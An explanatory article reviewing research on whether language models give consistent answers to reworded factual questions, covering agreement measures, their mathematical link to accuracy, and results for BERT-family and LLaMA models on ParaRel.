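# Do larger and better-trained language models answer reworded factual questions the same way?

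## What it means to give the same answer to a reworded question

The Scottish painter Anne Redpath died in Edinburgh in 1965. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may finish the sentence "Anne Redpath passed away in" with Edinburgh and the sentence "Anne Redpath's life ended in" with London. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) uses this pair to introduce the problem. Someone who knew where Redpath died would finish both sentences the same way. Paraphrase consistency is how often a model gives the same answer to different wordings of a question, whether or not the answer is right. Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly, normally in one fixed wording.

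### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In a simplified example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), only four words can follow "So long and thanks for", and "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. It answers a question the same way, because a question is also text to continue. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model makes "Charles" very likely, and after "Charles" it makes "Darwin" likely. Some older models, such as Google's BERT, instead fill a blank anywhere in a sentence, using the words on both sides of it.

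The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, of which a large model has billions. In the main stage, pretraining, the model predicts each token in a huge amount of text, most of it from the web, using the tokens before it. The training software adjusts the parameters to make the actual next tokens more probable. The model learns facts in the process because they help it predict text. For example, it can better complete "'A Room of One's Own' was written by" if its parameters link the book to Virginia Woolf. But *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) points out that nothing in this process explicitly targets consistency. Pretraining never compares the model's predictions for two phrasings of the same fact and penalises a mismatch.

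A base model has only been pretrained. It continues text, which doesn't always answer the question. Instruction tuning trains it further on example instructions and questions paired with suitable responses. Developers usually add another stage, in which people mark the better of two responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A model can therefore be larger (more parameters, or more training text) without having had more of this later training, and there is no obvious reason why size and later training should affect consistency equally.

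The method for choosing each token from the model's probabilities affects what a consistency test measures. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same model with the same text always produces the same output. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from about 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises the probability to 0.95, which makes sampling nearly greedy.

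Under sampling, a model can answer Edinburgh and then London to the very same sentence. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, therefore remove the randomness, so that a change of answer has to come from the change of wording. This costs some realism. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, and Jurafsky and Martin note that large models in practice rarely run that way, so ordinary users meet both kinds of variation at once. The two can come apart, though. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked out genes from the same experimental data under two closely similar instructions. Each instruction could give highly stable picks over repeated runs while the picks still differed between instructions. (The instructions also differed slightly in emphasis, so some of that difference may have been legitimate.)

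The Redpath test instead uses a fixed list of possible answers. Hagström and colleagues compute how probable the model makes each one after the sentence, and take the most probable as its answer. Elazar and colleagues justify using a list by noting that a model free to give any answer may well say that a programme first aired on "tv", which is reasonable English but useless as a fact. They concede that the list makes the task easier. It also forces an answer, because a model choosing among place names cannot indicate that it lacks the fact.

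### Agreement and correctness

Consistency and correctness are partly independent, so asking a model the same question in several wordings has four possible outcomes. The example answers below are invented.

| Case | "passed away in" | "life ended in" | "died in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | Edinburgh | Edinburgh | Edinburgh |
| Consistent and wrong | London | London | London |
| Inconsistent and sometimes right | Edinburgh | London | Edinburgh |
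| Inconsistent and never right | London | Glasgow | London |

Models often give the same wrong answer to different wordings of a question, so high agreement alone is poor evidence of knowledge. Elazar and colleagues include a dummy system that ignores the subject of the sentence and always names the most frequent answer for that type of fact. It is 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. Real models repeat their errors less consistently. On facts that LLaMA-65B, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, got wrong in every wording, Hagström and colleagues found that about half of all pairs of wordings still drew the same answer.

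Researchers disagree more about how to interpret answers that are sometimes right. Faghih and colleagues take them as a sign that the model has stored the fact but fails to retrieve it reliably. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when the model can write anything, because even someone who knew that the answer was a city would have thousands to choose from. The argument is weaker for fixed lists. One type of fact in Hagström and colleagues' data has only five continents as possible answers, and a system guessing at random in each of nine wordings would be right at least once about 87% of the time. A model's guesses also aren't random when it writes freely. For example, if a question asks for a city linked to a Scottish painter, Edinburgh is a sensible guess.

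Studies differ in how they decide whether two answers are the same. Elazar and colleagues measure consistency only on facts with a single right answer, because a model that names Albania as a neighbour of Greece in one wording and Bulgaria in another is right both times. They also do not treat a city and its country as contradictory. Exact word matching would count Glasgow and Scotland as different answers, and both are on the list of birthplaces in this type of test. Faghih and colleagues instead grade each reply to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and compare the grades. Two wrong answers, such as London and Glasgow, then count as the same result, while London and "I don't know" count as different ones. This method therefore cannot distinguish different wrong answers from the same wrong answer repeated.

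### Which rewordings count as paraphrases

*What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) defines quasi-paraphrases as sentences or phrases that convey approximately the same meaning in different words. It uses this looser definition because requiring exactly the same meaning is unworkable. Few would object to treating "seat" and "accommodate" as equivalent when describing how many students a school's buses hold, but "cram in" adds an opinion about the buses, and at least one linguist holds that any two forms contrast in meaning. The paper lists 25 ways to make a quasi-paraphrase, including swapping synonyms ("bought" for "acquired"), turning an active sentence into a passive one, and replacing an event with its likely outcome. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) finds that there is still no universally accepted definition of a paraphrase.

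Some items on that list are unsafe for testing facts. It includes "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" as a quasi-paraphrase of "Google bought YouTube", and a model that treated the two alike would be wrong. Bhagat and Hovy had two annotators judge sample pairs. The annotators accepted 95% of the synonym swaps, 85% of the changes of voice and 70% of the likely outcomes, but only 30% of the pairs that replaced a device with the person who operates it ("the plane took off", "the pilot took off"). Counting shared words does not help much, because a tiny edit can reverse a sentence's meaning. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) gives the example of removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do".

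Researchers therefore accept near-paraphrases and check them. Elazar and colleagues use sentences that experts wrote and corrected by hand. Graduate students judged a sample of the pairs and agreed with the experts on 95.5% of them. Faghih and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to write the rewordings. They discard any that share 80% or more of their words with the original, then run two automatic checks that the meaning is unchanged. Human annotators looked at about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the outcome in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

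Faulty rewordings could plausibly account for a third or more of the inconsistency measured in strong models, which would make those models look less consistent than they are. Faghih and colleagues checked for this by requiring a second judge, GPT-5, to approve each rewording of a set of grade-school maths problems. They then recomputed the mismatch rate, the share of questions whose result in the original wording differs from the majority result across wordings. The rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3 8B, a fairly weak model. The drops for the two GPT models amount to only about a dozen problems each, and the stricter filter may also have removed some valid but difficult rewordings.

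The fluency of the test sentences also affects the results. Hagström and colleagues point out that some of theirs are clumsy, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", although no reader would misunderstand them. On the types of fact with such wordings, LLaMA-65B gave the same answer to 77% of pairs when both sentences were natural and 62% when one was awkward. Real users also write clumsily, so whether to count this against the model is partly a matter of taste.

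In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write rewordings that keep a question's meaning but cause other models to get it wrong. In one version of the experiment, they took simple factual questions that GPT-5 had first answered correctly and wrote five rewordings of each. GPT-5 answered at least one of the five incorrectly for 25% of the questions. The figure was 71% for Qwen2.5-3B, a far smaller model. With only a single rewording, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer about 10% of the time. These figures measure what a deliberate search for failures can find, so they aren't comparable to figures from ordinary rewordings.

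### Why agreement matters, and whether it keeps pace

Faghih and colleagues observe that people's phrasing varies with language proficiency, dialect and culture, so an inconsistent model may serve some groups worse than others. In medicine the consequences could be serious. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the performance of clinical models varied by 8% to 50% with phrasing. Inconsistency also weakens benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to compare models, because a benchmark score is normally based on one wording of each question. The score can stay the same across wordings even when the individual answers change. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, Faghih and colleagues found that the small model Qwen-3 1.7B had the same accuracy whether it was scored on the original wording or by the majority result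 across wordings, yet the two methods gave different results on 23% of the questions. Consistency can also be checked without an answer key. If a question has one right answer and two wordings draw contradictory replies, at least one reply is wrong. Yu and colleagues treat such disagreement as a practical signal because it is hard to establish directly whether a model "knows" a fact. Agreement does not show that the replies are right, since a model can give the same wrong answer to both wordings.

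Models have become more accurate as they have grown and as developers have trained them further, but it is less clear whether their answers to reworded questions have become consistent at the same pace. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output or score changes when a prompt changes in wording or format but not in meaning. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that prompt sensitivity falls systematically with the number of parameters within a series of models, at least on the one dataset it reports for this comparison. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that sensitivity does not disappear with scale, citing a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model whose best and worst prompts lay 45 points apart. These findings are compatible, but neither paper compares the fall in sensitivity with the gain in accuracy.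 *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) comes closer to that comparison for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. It finds only small improvements in overall reliability over 24 months of model development, though its measure covers much besides wording.

Some researchers use fill-in-the-blank sentences like the ones about Redpath, while others ask open-ended questions or reword the prompts of entire benchmarks. Others compare one model before and after instruction tuning, analyze what happens inside models and the text they learned from, or try to train or prompt models to answer consistently. Their results are hard to compare because part of any rise in agreement follows automatically from higher accuracy, since a model that answers every wording correctly also answers every wording the same way.

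## The arithmetic that ties agreement to accuracy

Researchers measure agreement in several ways, which differ in how much agreement a model gains automatically from higher accuracy. Suppose a question has m wordings and a model answers c of them correctly. The last column of the table shows an invented case with five wordings, where the model answers London to the original wording and Edinburgh, the right answer, to the other four.

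| Measure | Value for one question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 if the answer to the original wording is right, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise agreement | pairs of wordings with the same answer, divided by all m(m−1)/2 pairs | 6/10 |
| Strict accuracy | 1 if c = m, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Any-wording accuracy | 1 if c is at least 1, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Mismatch rate | 1 if the result in the original wording differs from the majority result, otherwise 0 | 1 |
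| Split rate | 1 if the wordings produce at least two different results, otherwise 0 | 1 |

A model's score on a benchmark is the average of these values over all the questions. (Elazar and colleagues average within each type of fact first and then across types, which gives every type equal weight.)

If every reply is graded right or wrong, the split rate equals any-wording accuracy minus strict accuracy, because a question splits exactly when the model answers some wordings correctly and others incorrectly. This equality no longer holds when there is a third grade, such as the one Faghih and colleagues use in *Same Question, Different Answers* for replies that do not attempt an answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B had a split rate of 47% but answered only 2.4% of the questions correctly in at least one wording, so nearly all of its splits were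 between wrong answers and non-answers.

### A success rate for each question

Most of this arithmetic needs only one number per question: q, the chance that the model correctly answers a wording drawn at random from all the reasonable wordings of that question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call q the question's accessibility in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*. Even with greedy decoding, which gives each wording a fixed result, q can be between 0 and 1 because the model may answer some wordings correctly and others incorrectly.

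Accuracy (A) is the average of q over the questions, provided that the benchmark's own wordings are neither easier nor harder than the alternatives. This condition roughly holds in practice. In the 13-model study behind the SimpleQA figures, average accuracy on the paraphrases was usually a little lower than accuracy on the original wording, and always within about 7 points of it.

Now draw two wordings of the same question independently. The model answers both correctly with probability q² and both incorrectly with probability (1−q)². If only right and wrong count, then:

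- pairwise agreement is the average of q² + (1−q)²;
- strict accuracy with k wordings is the average of q^k;
- any-wording accuracy with k wordings is the average of 1 − (1−q)^k.

The independence assumption may not hold. One person or program usually writes all the wordings in a test set, so they may resemble each other more than unrelated users' phrasings would. A model tends to get similar wordings right or wrong together, so if the test wordings are more alike than users' phrasings, the test overstates agreement and strict accuracy and understates any-wording accuracy.

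A question contributes 100% agreement when q is 0 or 1, 82% when q is 0.1 or 0.9, and 50%, the minimum, when q is 0.5. So a model that used to fail on every wording of a question and now succeeds on half of them has become more accurate but less consistent on that question.

### How partial learning lowers agreement

Take three imaginary models that answer half of the questions correctly in every wording. They differ only on the other half.

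| | Small model | Larger model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| q on the easier half | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| q on the harder half | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Pairwise agreement (right/wrong) | 100% | 75% | 91% |
| Strict accuracy, four wordings | 50% | 53% | 83% |
| Any-wording accuracy, four wordings | 50% | 97% | over 99% |
| Split rate, four wordings | 0% | 44% | 17% |

The larger model is at least as accurate as the small one on every question, yet its agreement is 25 points lower. Its agreement is 50% on the harder half and 100% on the easier half, which averages to 75%. With four wordings, the chance of getting a harder question right every time is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so strict accuracy barely rises. The chance of getting it right at least once is about 94%, so any-wording accuracy nearly doubles. From this model to the largest, by contrast, agreement rises by 16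 points, while accuracy rises by 20 and strict accuracy by 30.

Real models with the same average accuracy can also differ in this way. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models whose average accuracies across wordings were within 2 points. For 53% of the pairs, strict accuracy and any-wording accuracy over five wordings ranked the two models in opposite orders. The most extreme pair was Llama-3 8B and its successor Llama-3.1 8B on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. Their averages were within 0.1 points, but the older model was 10.0 points ahead on strict accuracy and 9.3 points behind on any-wording accuracy. With only two wordings, the trade-off is exact, because strict and any-wording accuracy add up to twice the average accuracy. If two models have equal averages, the one that is ahead on strict accuracy must be behind on any-wording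 accuracy by the same amount.

### Limits at high and low accuracy

Agreement between wordings cannot stay low as accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose a model has accuracy A in every wording, so it gets a share 1−A of the questions wrong in each. Even if the errors in two wordings never fall on the same question, they affect at most 2(1−A) of the questions. The model answers the rest correctly both times, so agreement is at least 2A−1. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proves the general form of this inequality for a model and a compressed copy of it, showing that the share of questions both get right is at least the sum of their accuracies minus 1.

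The bound is informative only when accuracy, A, is above one half. It guarantees at least 80% agreement at 90% accuracy and at least 98% at 99% accuracy. Agreement can fall below accuracy by at most the error rate, so any shortfall must shrink to zero as accuracy approaches 100%. The bound does not assume that errors on different wordings are independent.

If the wordings are independent random draws, agreement has a higher floor, 1 − 2A(1−A). Agreement equals this floor when q, the chance of a right answer, is the same for every question, and exceeds it when some questions are harder than others. The floor is 62.5% at 75% accuracy, 82% at 90% and 90.5% at 95%. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares computer vision models with people, gives the same 90.5% for two observers who answer independently and are each right 95% of the time.

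When accuracy is high, the agreement floor rises faster than accuracy does, gaining 8.5 points as accuracy goes from 90% to 95%. Among strong models, agreement could therefore easily gain more points than accuracy without any change in how the models handle wording.

Low accuracy, by contrast, does not limit how high agreement can be. A model that has learned nothing about a task can look very consistent by always giving the same answer, as Elazar and colleagues' dummy system does. A fall in agreement may be the first sign that such a model has started to learn.

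### Different wrong answers

The formulas so far treat answers only as right or wrong. To measure how often the answers match, let p be the share of a question's wordings that produce a particular answer. Two random wordings both get that answer with probability p², so agreement is the sum of p² over all the answers the model gives.

This can reverse the result of the worked example, so that agreement rises with accuracy. The small model's 100% agreement relied on treating all its failures as identical. Suppose instead that wrong answers always differ. The small model's agreement is then 50%, all of it from the easier half. The larger model also answers both wordings correctly for a quarter of the pairs in the harder half, so its agreement is 62.5%.

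How agreement changes depends on how often wrong answers match. If two wrong answers to the same question match half the time, agreement falls from 75% for the small model to about 69% for the larger one. If they match a third of the time, agreement stays the same. Hagström and colleagues found that about half matched for LLaMA-65B, but they used fixed lists of possible answers, and matches should be rarer when a model can write anything.

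The choice of labels also makes a large difference in real data. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues found that LLaMA-3 8B's results differed between two wordings of a problem 11% of the time when they labeled answers only as right or wrong, and 45% when they counted different wrong answers separately. A study that compares grades and one that compares answers could therefore correctly report opposite trends for the same two models.

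### The number of wordings and random noise

Strict accuracy falls as researchers add wordings, because each new wording is another chance to fail. The larger model's strict accuracy in the example is 62.5% with two wordings, 53% with four and 50.2% with eight. Any-wording accuracy climbs towards 100% over the same range. Neither figure is very informative without the number of wordings, and a model that answers five wordings correctly may still fail on a sixth.

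To compare a study that has eight wordings per question with one that has four, researchers can take every possible set of four from the eight and average the results. If a model answers six of the eight correctly, 15 of the 70 possible sets contain only correct answers, so the question scores 15/70, or 21%. Estimating q as 6/8 and computing q⁴ would give 32%, which is too high. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* averages over sets.

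Pairwise agreement avoids this problem because it always compares two wordings. A smaller problem arises when researchers compute it by squaring the observed shares, as Faghih and colleagues do. Squaring also counts pairs that match a wording with itself, and those pairs always agree. With eight wordings, this understates disagreement by one eighth.

Sampled replies to the same wording can differ by chance, so a study must measure that variation before attributing disagreement to rewording. Faghih and colleagues measured both for four models on three benchmarks, with seven wordings per question and five sampled replies per wording. On TruthfulQA, two replies by Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed, so wording accounted for 10.6 points. Different wordings produced more disagreement than repeated samples in 11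 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for any difference.

Asking a model a question once in each of five wordings, instead of five times in the same wording, raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points. It lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Testing reliability by running one prompt many times therefore tends to overestimate it.

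Greedy decoding does not remove all of this noise, because the software and hardware that run a model can produce slightly different results each time. Faghih and colleagues found that repeated greedy runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, compared with up to 16.4% for different wordings. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which ran reasoning tasks repeatedly, also found variation at temperature 0. This noise hardly matters for weak models, but it could make up a good part of the disagreement in a strong model that disagrees with itself only a few per cent of the time.

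### Three meanings of "rises faster"

The claim that accuracy rises faster than agreement can be read in at least three ways, which can lead to different conclusions from the same numbers. For example, accuracy might rise from 50% to 75% while agreement rises from 80% to 92%.

| Scale | Accuracy | Agreement | Which rises faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 25 | 12 | Accuracy |
| Share of remaining failures removed | 50% | 60% | Agreement |
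| Log-odds gained | 1.10 | 1.06 | Almost level |

Percentage points are the easiest to understand, but they favour whichever measure starts lower, which is often accuracy. Right/wrong agreement between random wordings can never be below 50%, so it can rise by at most 50 points, while accuracy can rise by up to 100.

Improvement can be measured by the share of failures removed. Wrong answers fell by half, from 50% to 25%, and disagreements fell by three fifths, from 20% to 8%. This measure arguably matters most to someone who has to deal with the failures.

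Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the success rate divided by the failure rate. The odds tripled for accuracy, from 1 to 3, and rose by a factor of nearly 2.9 for agreement, from 4 to 11.5. The log-odds scale treats successes and failures symmetrically and has no upper limit, but it magnifies small changes near 100%. A rise from 99% to 99.5%, which a few faulty paraphrases could produce on their own, counts as much as a rise from 50% to about 67%.

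None of these scales removes the part of the rise in agreement that follows from accuracy alone. To remove it, it is more useful to ask how much of a model's success and failure depends on wording.

### How much of the variation comes from wording

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, answer this with a standard result from statistics. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over all wordings of all questions, the variance of these scores is A(1−A), and it splits into two parts:

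A(1−A) = average of q(1−q) + variance of q

If q is the share of a question's wordings that the model answers correctly, the average of q(1−q) is the variance among wordings of the same question. The variance of q is the variance among questions, some of which are harder than others. Agreement equals 1 minus twice the variance among wordings. At 80% accuracy, the two variances add up to 0.16. If the model gets each question right in either all wordings or none, the variance among wordings is zero and agreement is 100%. If it gets every question right in exactly 80% of wordings, all the variance is among wordings and agreement is 68%.

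The useful quantity is the share of the variance that comes from wording. Subtracting it from 1 gives Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that corrects agreement for the amount expected from accuracy alone. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses kappa, which it calls "error consistency", to compare image-recognition models with people, and notes that kappa is not independent of accuracy even though it corrects for it. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that kappa is undefined when both sides are perfect, because there are no errors to compare.

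A high share of variance due to wording is a bad sign only if the total variance is also substantial. In the three imaginary models, wording accounts for none of the small model's variance, 67% of the larger model's and 95% of the largest model's. The largest model has the highest share even though it is far more dependable than the larger one. It gets almost everything right most of the time, so little besides wording is left to explain its few failures.

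Srikanth and colleagues tested inference rather than factual recall. In one problem, a woman throws a bowling ball down an alley, and the hypothesis is that she is getting a strike. The model must decide whether learning that the ball first falls in the gutter strengthens or weakens that hypothesis. Other problems ask which of two explanations better fits a short story. The researchers collected 7,782 paraphrases of 1,000 problems from crowdworkers, and one of the researchers checked every paraphrase. After training on the task, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, reached 78% to 88% accuracy and 86% to 92% agreement across the four datasets. By the formula above, wording accounts for 37% to 45% of the variance.

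To see the effect of pretraining, Srikanth and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion tokens, and then gave all of them the same training on the task. Accuracy and agreement both rose at every step. Up to 100 million tokens, agreement rose faster than accuracy alone would explain, and the share of variance from wording fell. After that the share hardly changed. Agreement went on rising, but only about as much as the higher accuracy implied. (The model with the least text was also smaller, at 45 million parameters instead of 125 million, so the first step mixes two causes.)

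By contrast, more training on the task itself lowered agreement. When trained on 5% or less of the available examples, the large version of RoBERTa gave every problem the same label, so it was highly consistent but about 50% accurate. With more examples, its accuracy rose and its agreement fell, much as they did between the small and larger imaginary models.

These results may not carry over to factual questions. The inference problems supply the evidence and offer only two answers, whereas answering a factual question depends on what the model has stored, and there may be thousands of wrong answers. Measured consistency also depends on which paraphrases are used. On three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent across machine-written paraphrases than across human ones, which were more varied. Many later studies rely on machine-written paraphrases.

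*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same split to recent models, mostly on multiple-choice benchmarks. Changes to the prompt account for roughly half the variance in most of the models with downloadable parameters, and for more than 25% in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Those changes include typos, stray punctuation and paraphrases, and the paraphrases generally harmed performance much less than the typos did. The researchers ran each test only once, so their figures include random noise and are upper limits on the effect of the changes themselves.

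## Fill-in-the-blank tests on models of different sizes

Much of the early work on consistency used cloze prompts, which are sentences with a blank to fill, such as "Homeland premiered on ___". The best-known set is ParaRel, which Elazar and colleagues built in 2021. It contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. A relation is a type of fact that links two things, such as "was born in" or "is the capital of". Each pattern has a slot for each of the two things.

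### How ParaRel works

The facts come from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia. For each relation, Elazar and colleagues started with the single pattern in LAMA, an earlier test of factual knowledge. They added correct paraphrases from an automatically generated collection, patterns from Wikipedia sentences that mention both halves of a known fact, and some patterns of their own. Two more experts then corrected the list and discarded any pattern they could not agree on. The final relations had 2 to 20 patterns each, with an average of 8.6.

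The graduate students who checked a sample of the paraphrases also judged 61 pairs that were not paraphrases, and answered as expected on 98.3% of them. They looked again at any pair where they disagreed with the researchers, so the agreement figures are probably a little too high.

Elazar and colleagues measured agreement on the 31 relations that allow only one right answer. BERT and its relatives fill a blank with one token at a time, so the team also dropped every fact whose answer was longer than one token for any of the models. That left 26,813 facts across all the relations.

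One of these facts is that Nissan makes the Nissan Livina Geniss, a car. Three of the patterns are "[X] is produced by [Y]", "[X] is created by [Y]" and "[X], created by [Y]". The test program inserts the car's name, leaves the maker blank and takes the company on the answer list to which the model gives the highest probability. BERT-large, the bigger of the two standard BERT models, answers Nissan, Renault and Renault. Only one of the three pairs of answers matches, so pairwise agreement is 1/3. Accuracy uses only the original LAMA pattern, here "is produced by", so the model scores 1. Any-wording accuracy is also 1, but strict accuracy is 0. The full test repeats this with every pattern for the relation.

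Elazar and colleagues give BERT-large's answers to several other facts:

| Subject | Right answer | BERT-large's answers in three wordings | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Livina Geniss | Nissan | Nissan, Renault, Renault | 1 of 3 |
| Adriaan Pauw (birthplace) | Amsterdam | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg | 0 of 3 |
| iCloud (developer) | Apple | Microsoft, Google, Sony | 0 of 3 |
| Yahoo! Messenger (developer) | Yahoo | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | 3 of 3 |
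| Wales (capital) | Cardiff | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | 3 of 3 |

The model answered "Madagascar" when the prompt was "Adriaan Pauw is native to ___". "Native to" arguably suits a country better than a city, so the wording may partly explain the answer.

### BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three models from 2018 and 2019, each in a smaller and a larger version. ALBERT is a compact relative of BERT that uses the same parameters in every layer. All figures are percentages.

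| Model | Accuracy | Pairwise agreement | Strict accuracy | Any-wording accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 | 63.0 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 | 65.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0 | 52.1 | 16.4 | 56.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 | 60.1 |
| ALBERT-base | 29.8 | 49.8 | 16.7 | 45.8 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7 | 52.1 | 23.8 | 58.8 |

The larger version scores higher on every measure in all three families. Agreement is still low, at 61% for the best model, even though the models only have to choose from a list.

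Agreement varies far more between relations than between model sizes. BERT-large's agreement is 92% on capitals and 44% on ownership. Across relations, the standard deviation of agreement is between 18 and 24 points for these six models, while the larger versions gain only 2 to 4 points on average. The models were all tested on the same relations, so the comparison between sizes is fair, but a different selection of relations could easily have given different gains.

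Subtracting strict accuracy from any-wording accuracy gives the share of facts that a model gets right in some wordings and wrong in others. From the smaller to the larger model, this share hardly changes for BERT (36.0% to 36.2%) and falls for RoBERTa (39.8% to 37.6%), but rises for ALBERT (29.1% to 35.0%). The larger ALBERT gets many more facts right in at least one wording, but often not in all of them. The larger model in the previous section's worked example showed the same partial learning.

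Agreement is higher on facts that a model gets right in at least one wording. For BERT-large it is 65.2% on those facts and 48.1% on the rest, and the gap is between 12 and 18 points for all six models. Elazar and colleagues conclude that models are more consistent when they have the knowledge. That is plausible, but part of the gap is automatic, because every fact that a model gets right in all wordings is in the first group and has 100% agreement. Inconsistent guessing narrows the gap, because a model that gives different answers to different wordings has more chances to get one right.

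This split helps explain why ALBERT's agreement rose by only 2.3 points between the small and the large version. About 2 of those points came from the 13% of all facts that moved from the group with no right answers, where agreement is about 41%, to the group with at least one, where it is about 56%. Within the groups, agreement rose by only 1.2 points on facts with at least one right answer and fell by 0.9 points on facts with none. BERT and RoBERTa improved within both groups.

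The larger ALBERT model was less consistent than the smaller one on the most similar wordings. Some ParaRel patterns share their vocabulary and basic grammatical structure, and differ only in details such as tense or word order. Agreement on these patterns fell from 72.6% for ALBERT-base to 67.3% for ALBERT-xxlarge. On pairs that differ only in syntax, it fell from 62.3% to 51.7%. The corresponding changes for BERT and RoBERTa were all under 3 points.

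### More training text

Scale can also mean more training text. Elazar and colleagues tested four RoBERTa models trained on samples of Wikipedia and books, ranging from 1 million to 1 billion words.

| Training text | Accuracy | Pairwise agreement | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 11.2 | 37.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 million words | 17.3 | 29.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 million words | 22.1 | 31.5 | 3.7 |
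| 1 billion words | 38.0 | 50.6 | 18.0 |

Over the first two steps, accuracy doubles while agreement falls by almost 6 points. In the last step, agreement rises by 19 points and accuracy by 16. A study that stopped at 100 million words would therefore have found that consistency gets worse as accuracy rises, while one that started there would have found that both improve, with consistency improving slightly faster.

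The smallest model gets fewer than 3% of facts right in every wording, so its high agreement must come mostly from repeating the same wrong answers. The three smaller models are all less accurate than the dummy system that always names the most common answer, which scores 23.1%. The smallest model has far fewer parameters than the others, and Elazar and colleagues tested only one of the three available training runs for each size, so the exact size of the dip is uncertain. When Srikanth and colleagues tested a similar series of models on inference problems, agreement rose at every step, but those models had all had further training on the task.

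Training on more text does not always help much. The standard RoBERTa-base was trained on about 30 times as much text as the billion-word model, but its accuracy is only 1.0 point higher and its agreement 1.5 points higher, while its strict accuracy is 1.6 points lower. This may be because Wikipedia makes up only a small part of the standard model's training data. Elazar and colleagues suggest that other text may contradict the facts in Wikipedia or cause the model to forget them. They offer the same explanation for BERT's lead over its two successors, since Wikipedia was BERT's main source. ParaRel's facts come from a dataset aligned with Wikipedia, so models trained mainly on Wikipedia may have an advantage on it.

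### LLaMA on a cleaned-up ParaRel

Two years later, Hagström and colleagues found errors in ParaRel. For example, it lists Audi as the maker of the Audi R8 twice, once for a racing prototype and once for a sports car, and it names both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD. They removed the duplicates and dropped the relation "official language" because 280 of its 900 entries were duplicates. Their version, ParaRel*, has 30 relations and 21,830 facts. The cleaning made little difference to the scores, with BERT-large's agreement falling from 61% to 60%.

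They used it to test LLaMA, the family of models that Meta released in 2023.

| Model | Accuracy | Pairwise agreement | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 67 | 67 | 36 |
| LLaMA-13B | 70 | 68 | 39 |
| LLaMA-30B | 75 | 70 | 42 |
| LLaMA-65B | 75 | 71 | 43 |

Agreement rises by about one percentage point each time the number of parameters doubles. At that pace, going from 71% to 90% would take at least 15 more doublings, or a model tens of thousands of times larger than LLaMA-65B. Increasing size alone therefore helps little on this test. This calculation is not a forecast, because developers have also improved models in other ways.

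The increase in agreement came from pairs of wordings that both got the right answer. On facts that a model got right at least once, the share of such pairs rose from 63% for LLaMA-7B to 69% for LLaMA-65B, while overall agreement on those facts rose from 69% to 73%. So the share of pairs that matched on a wrong answer fell slightly. On facts that a model never got right, agreement rose from 48% to 50% between the two smallest models and did not rise further.

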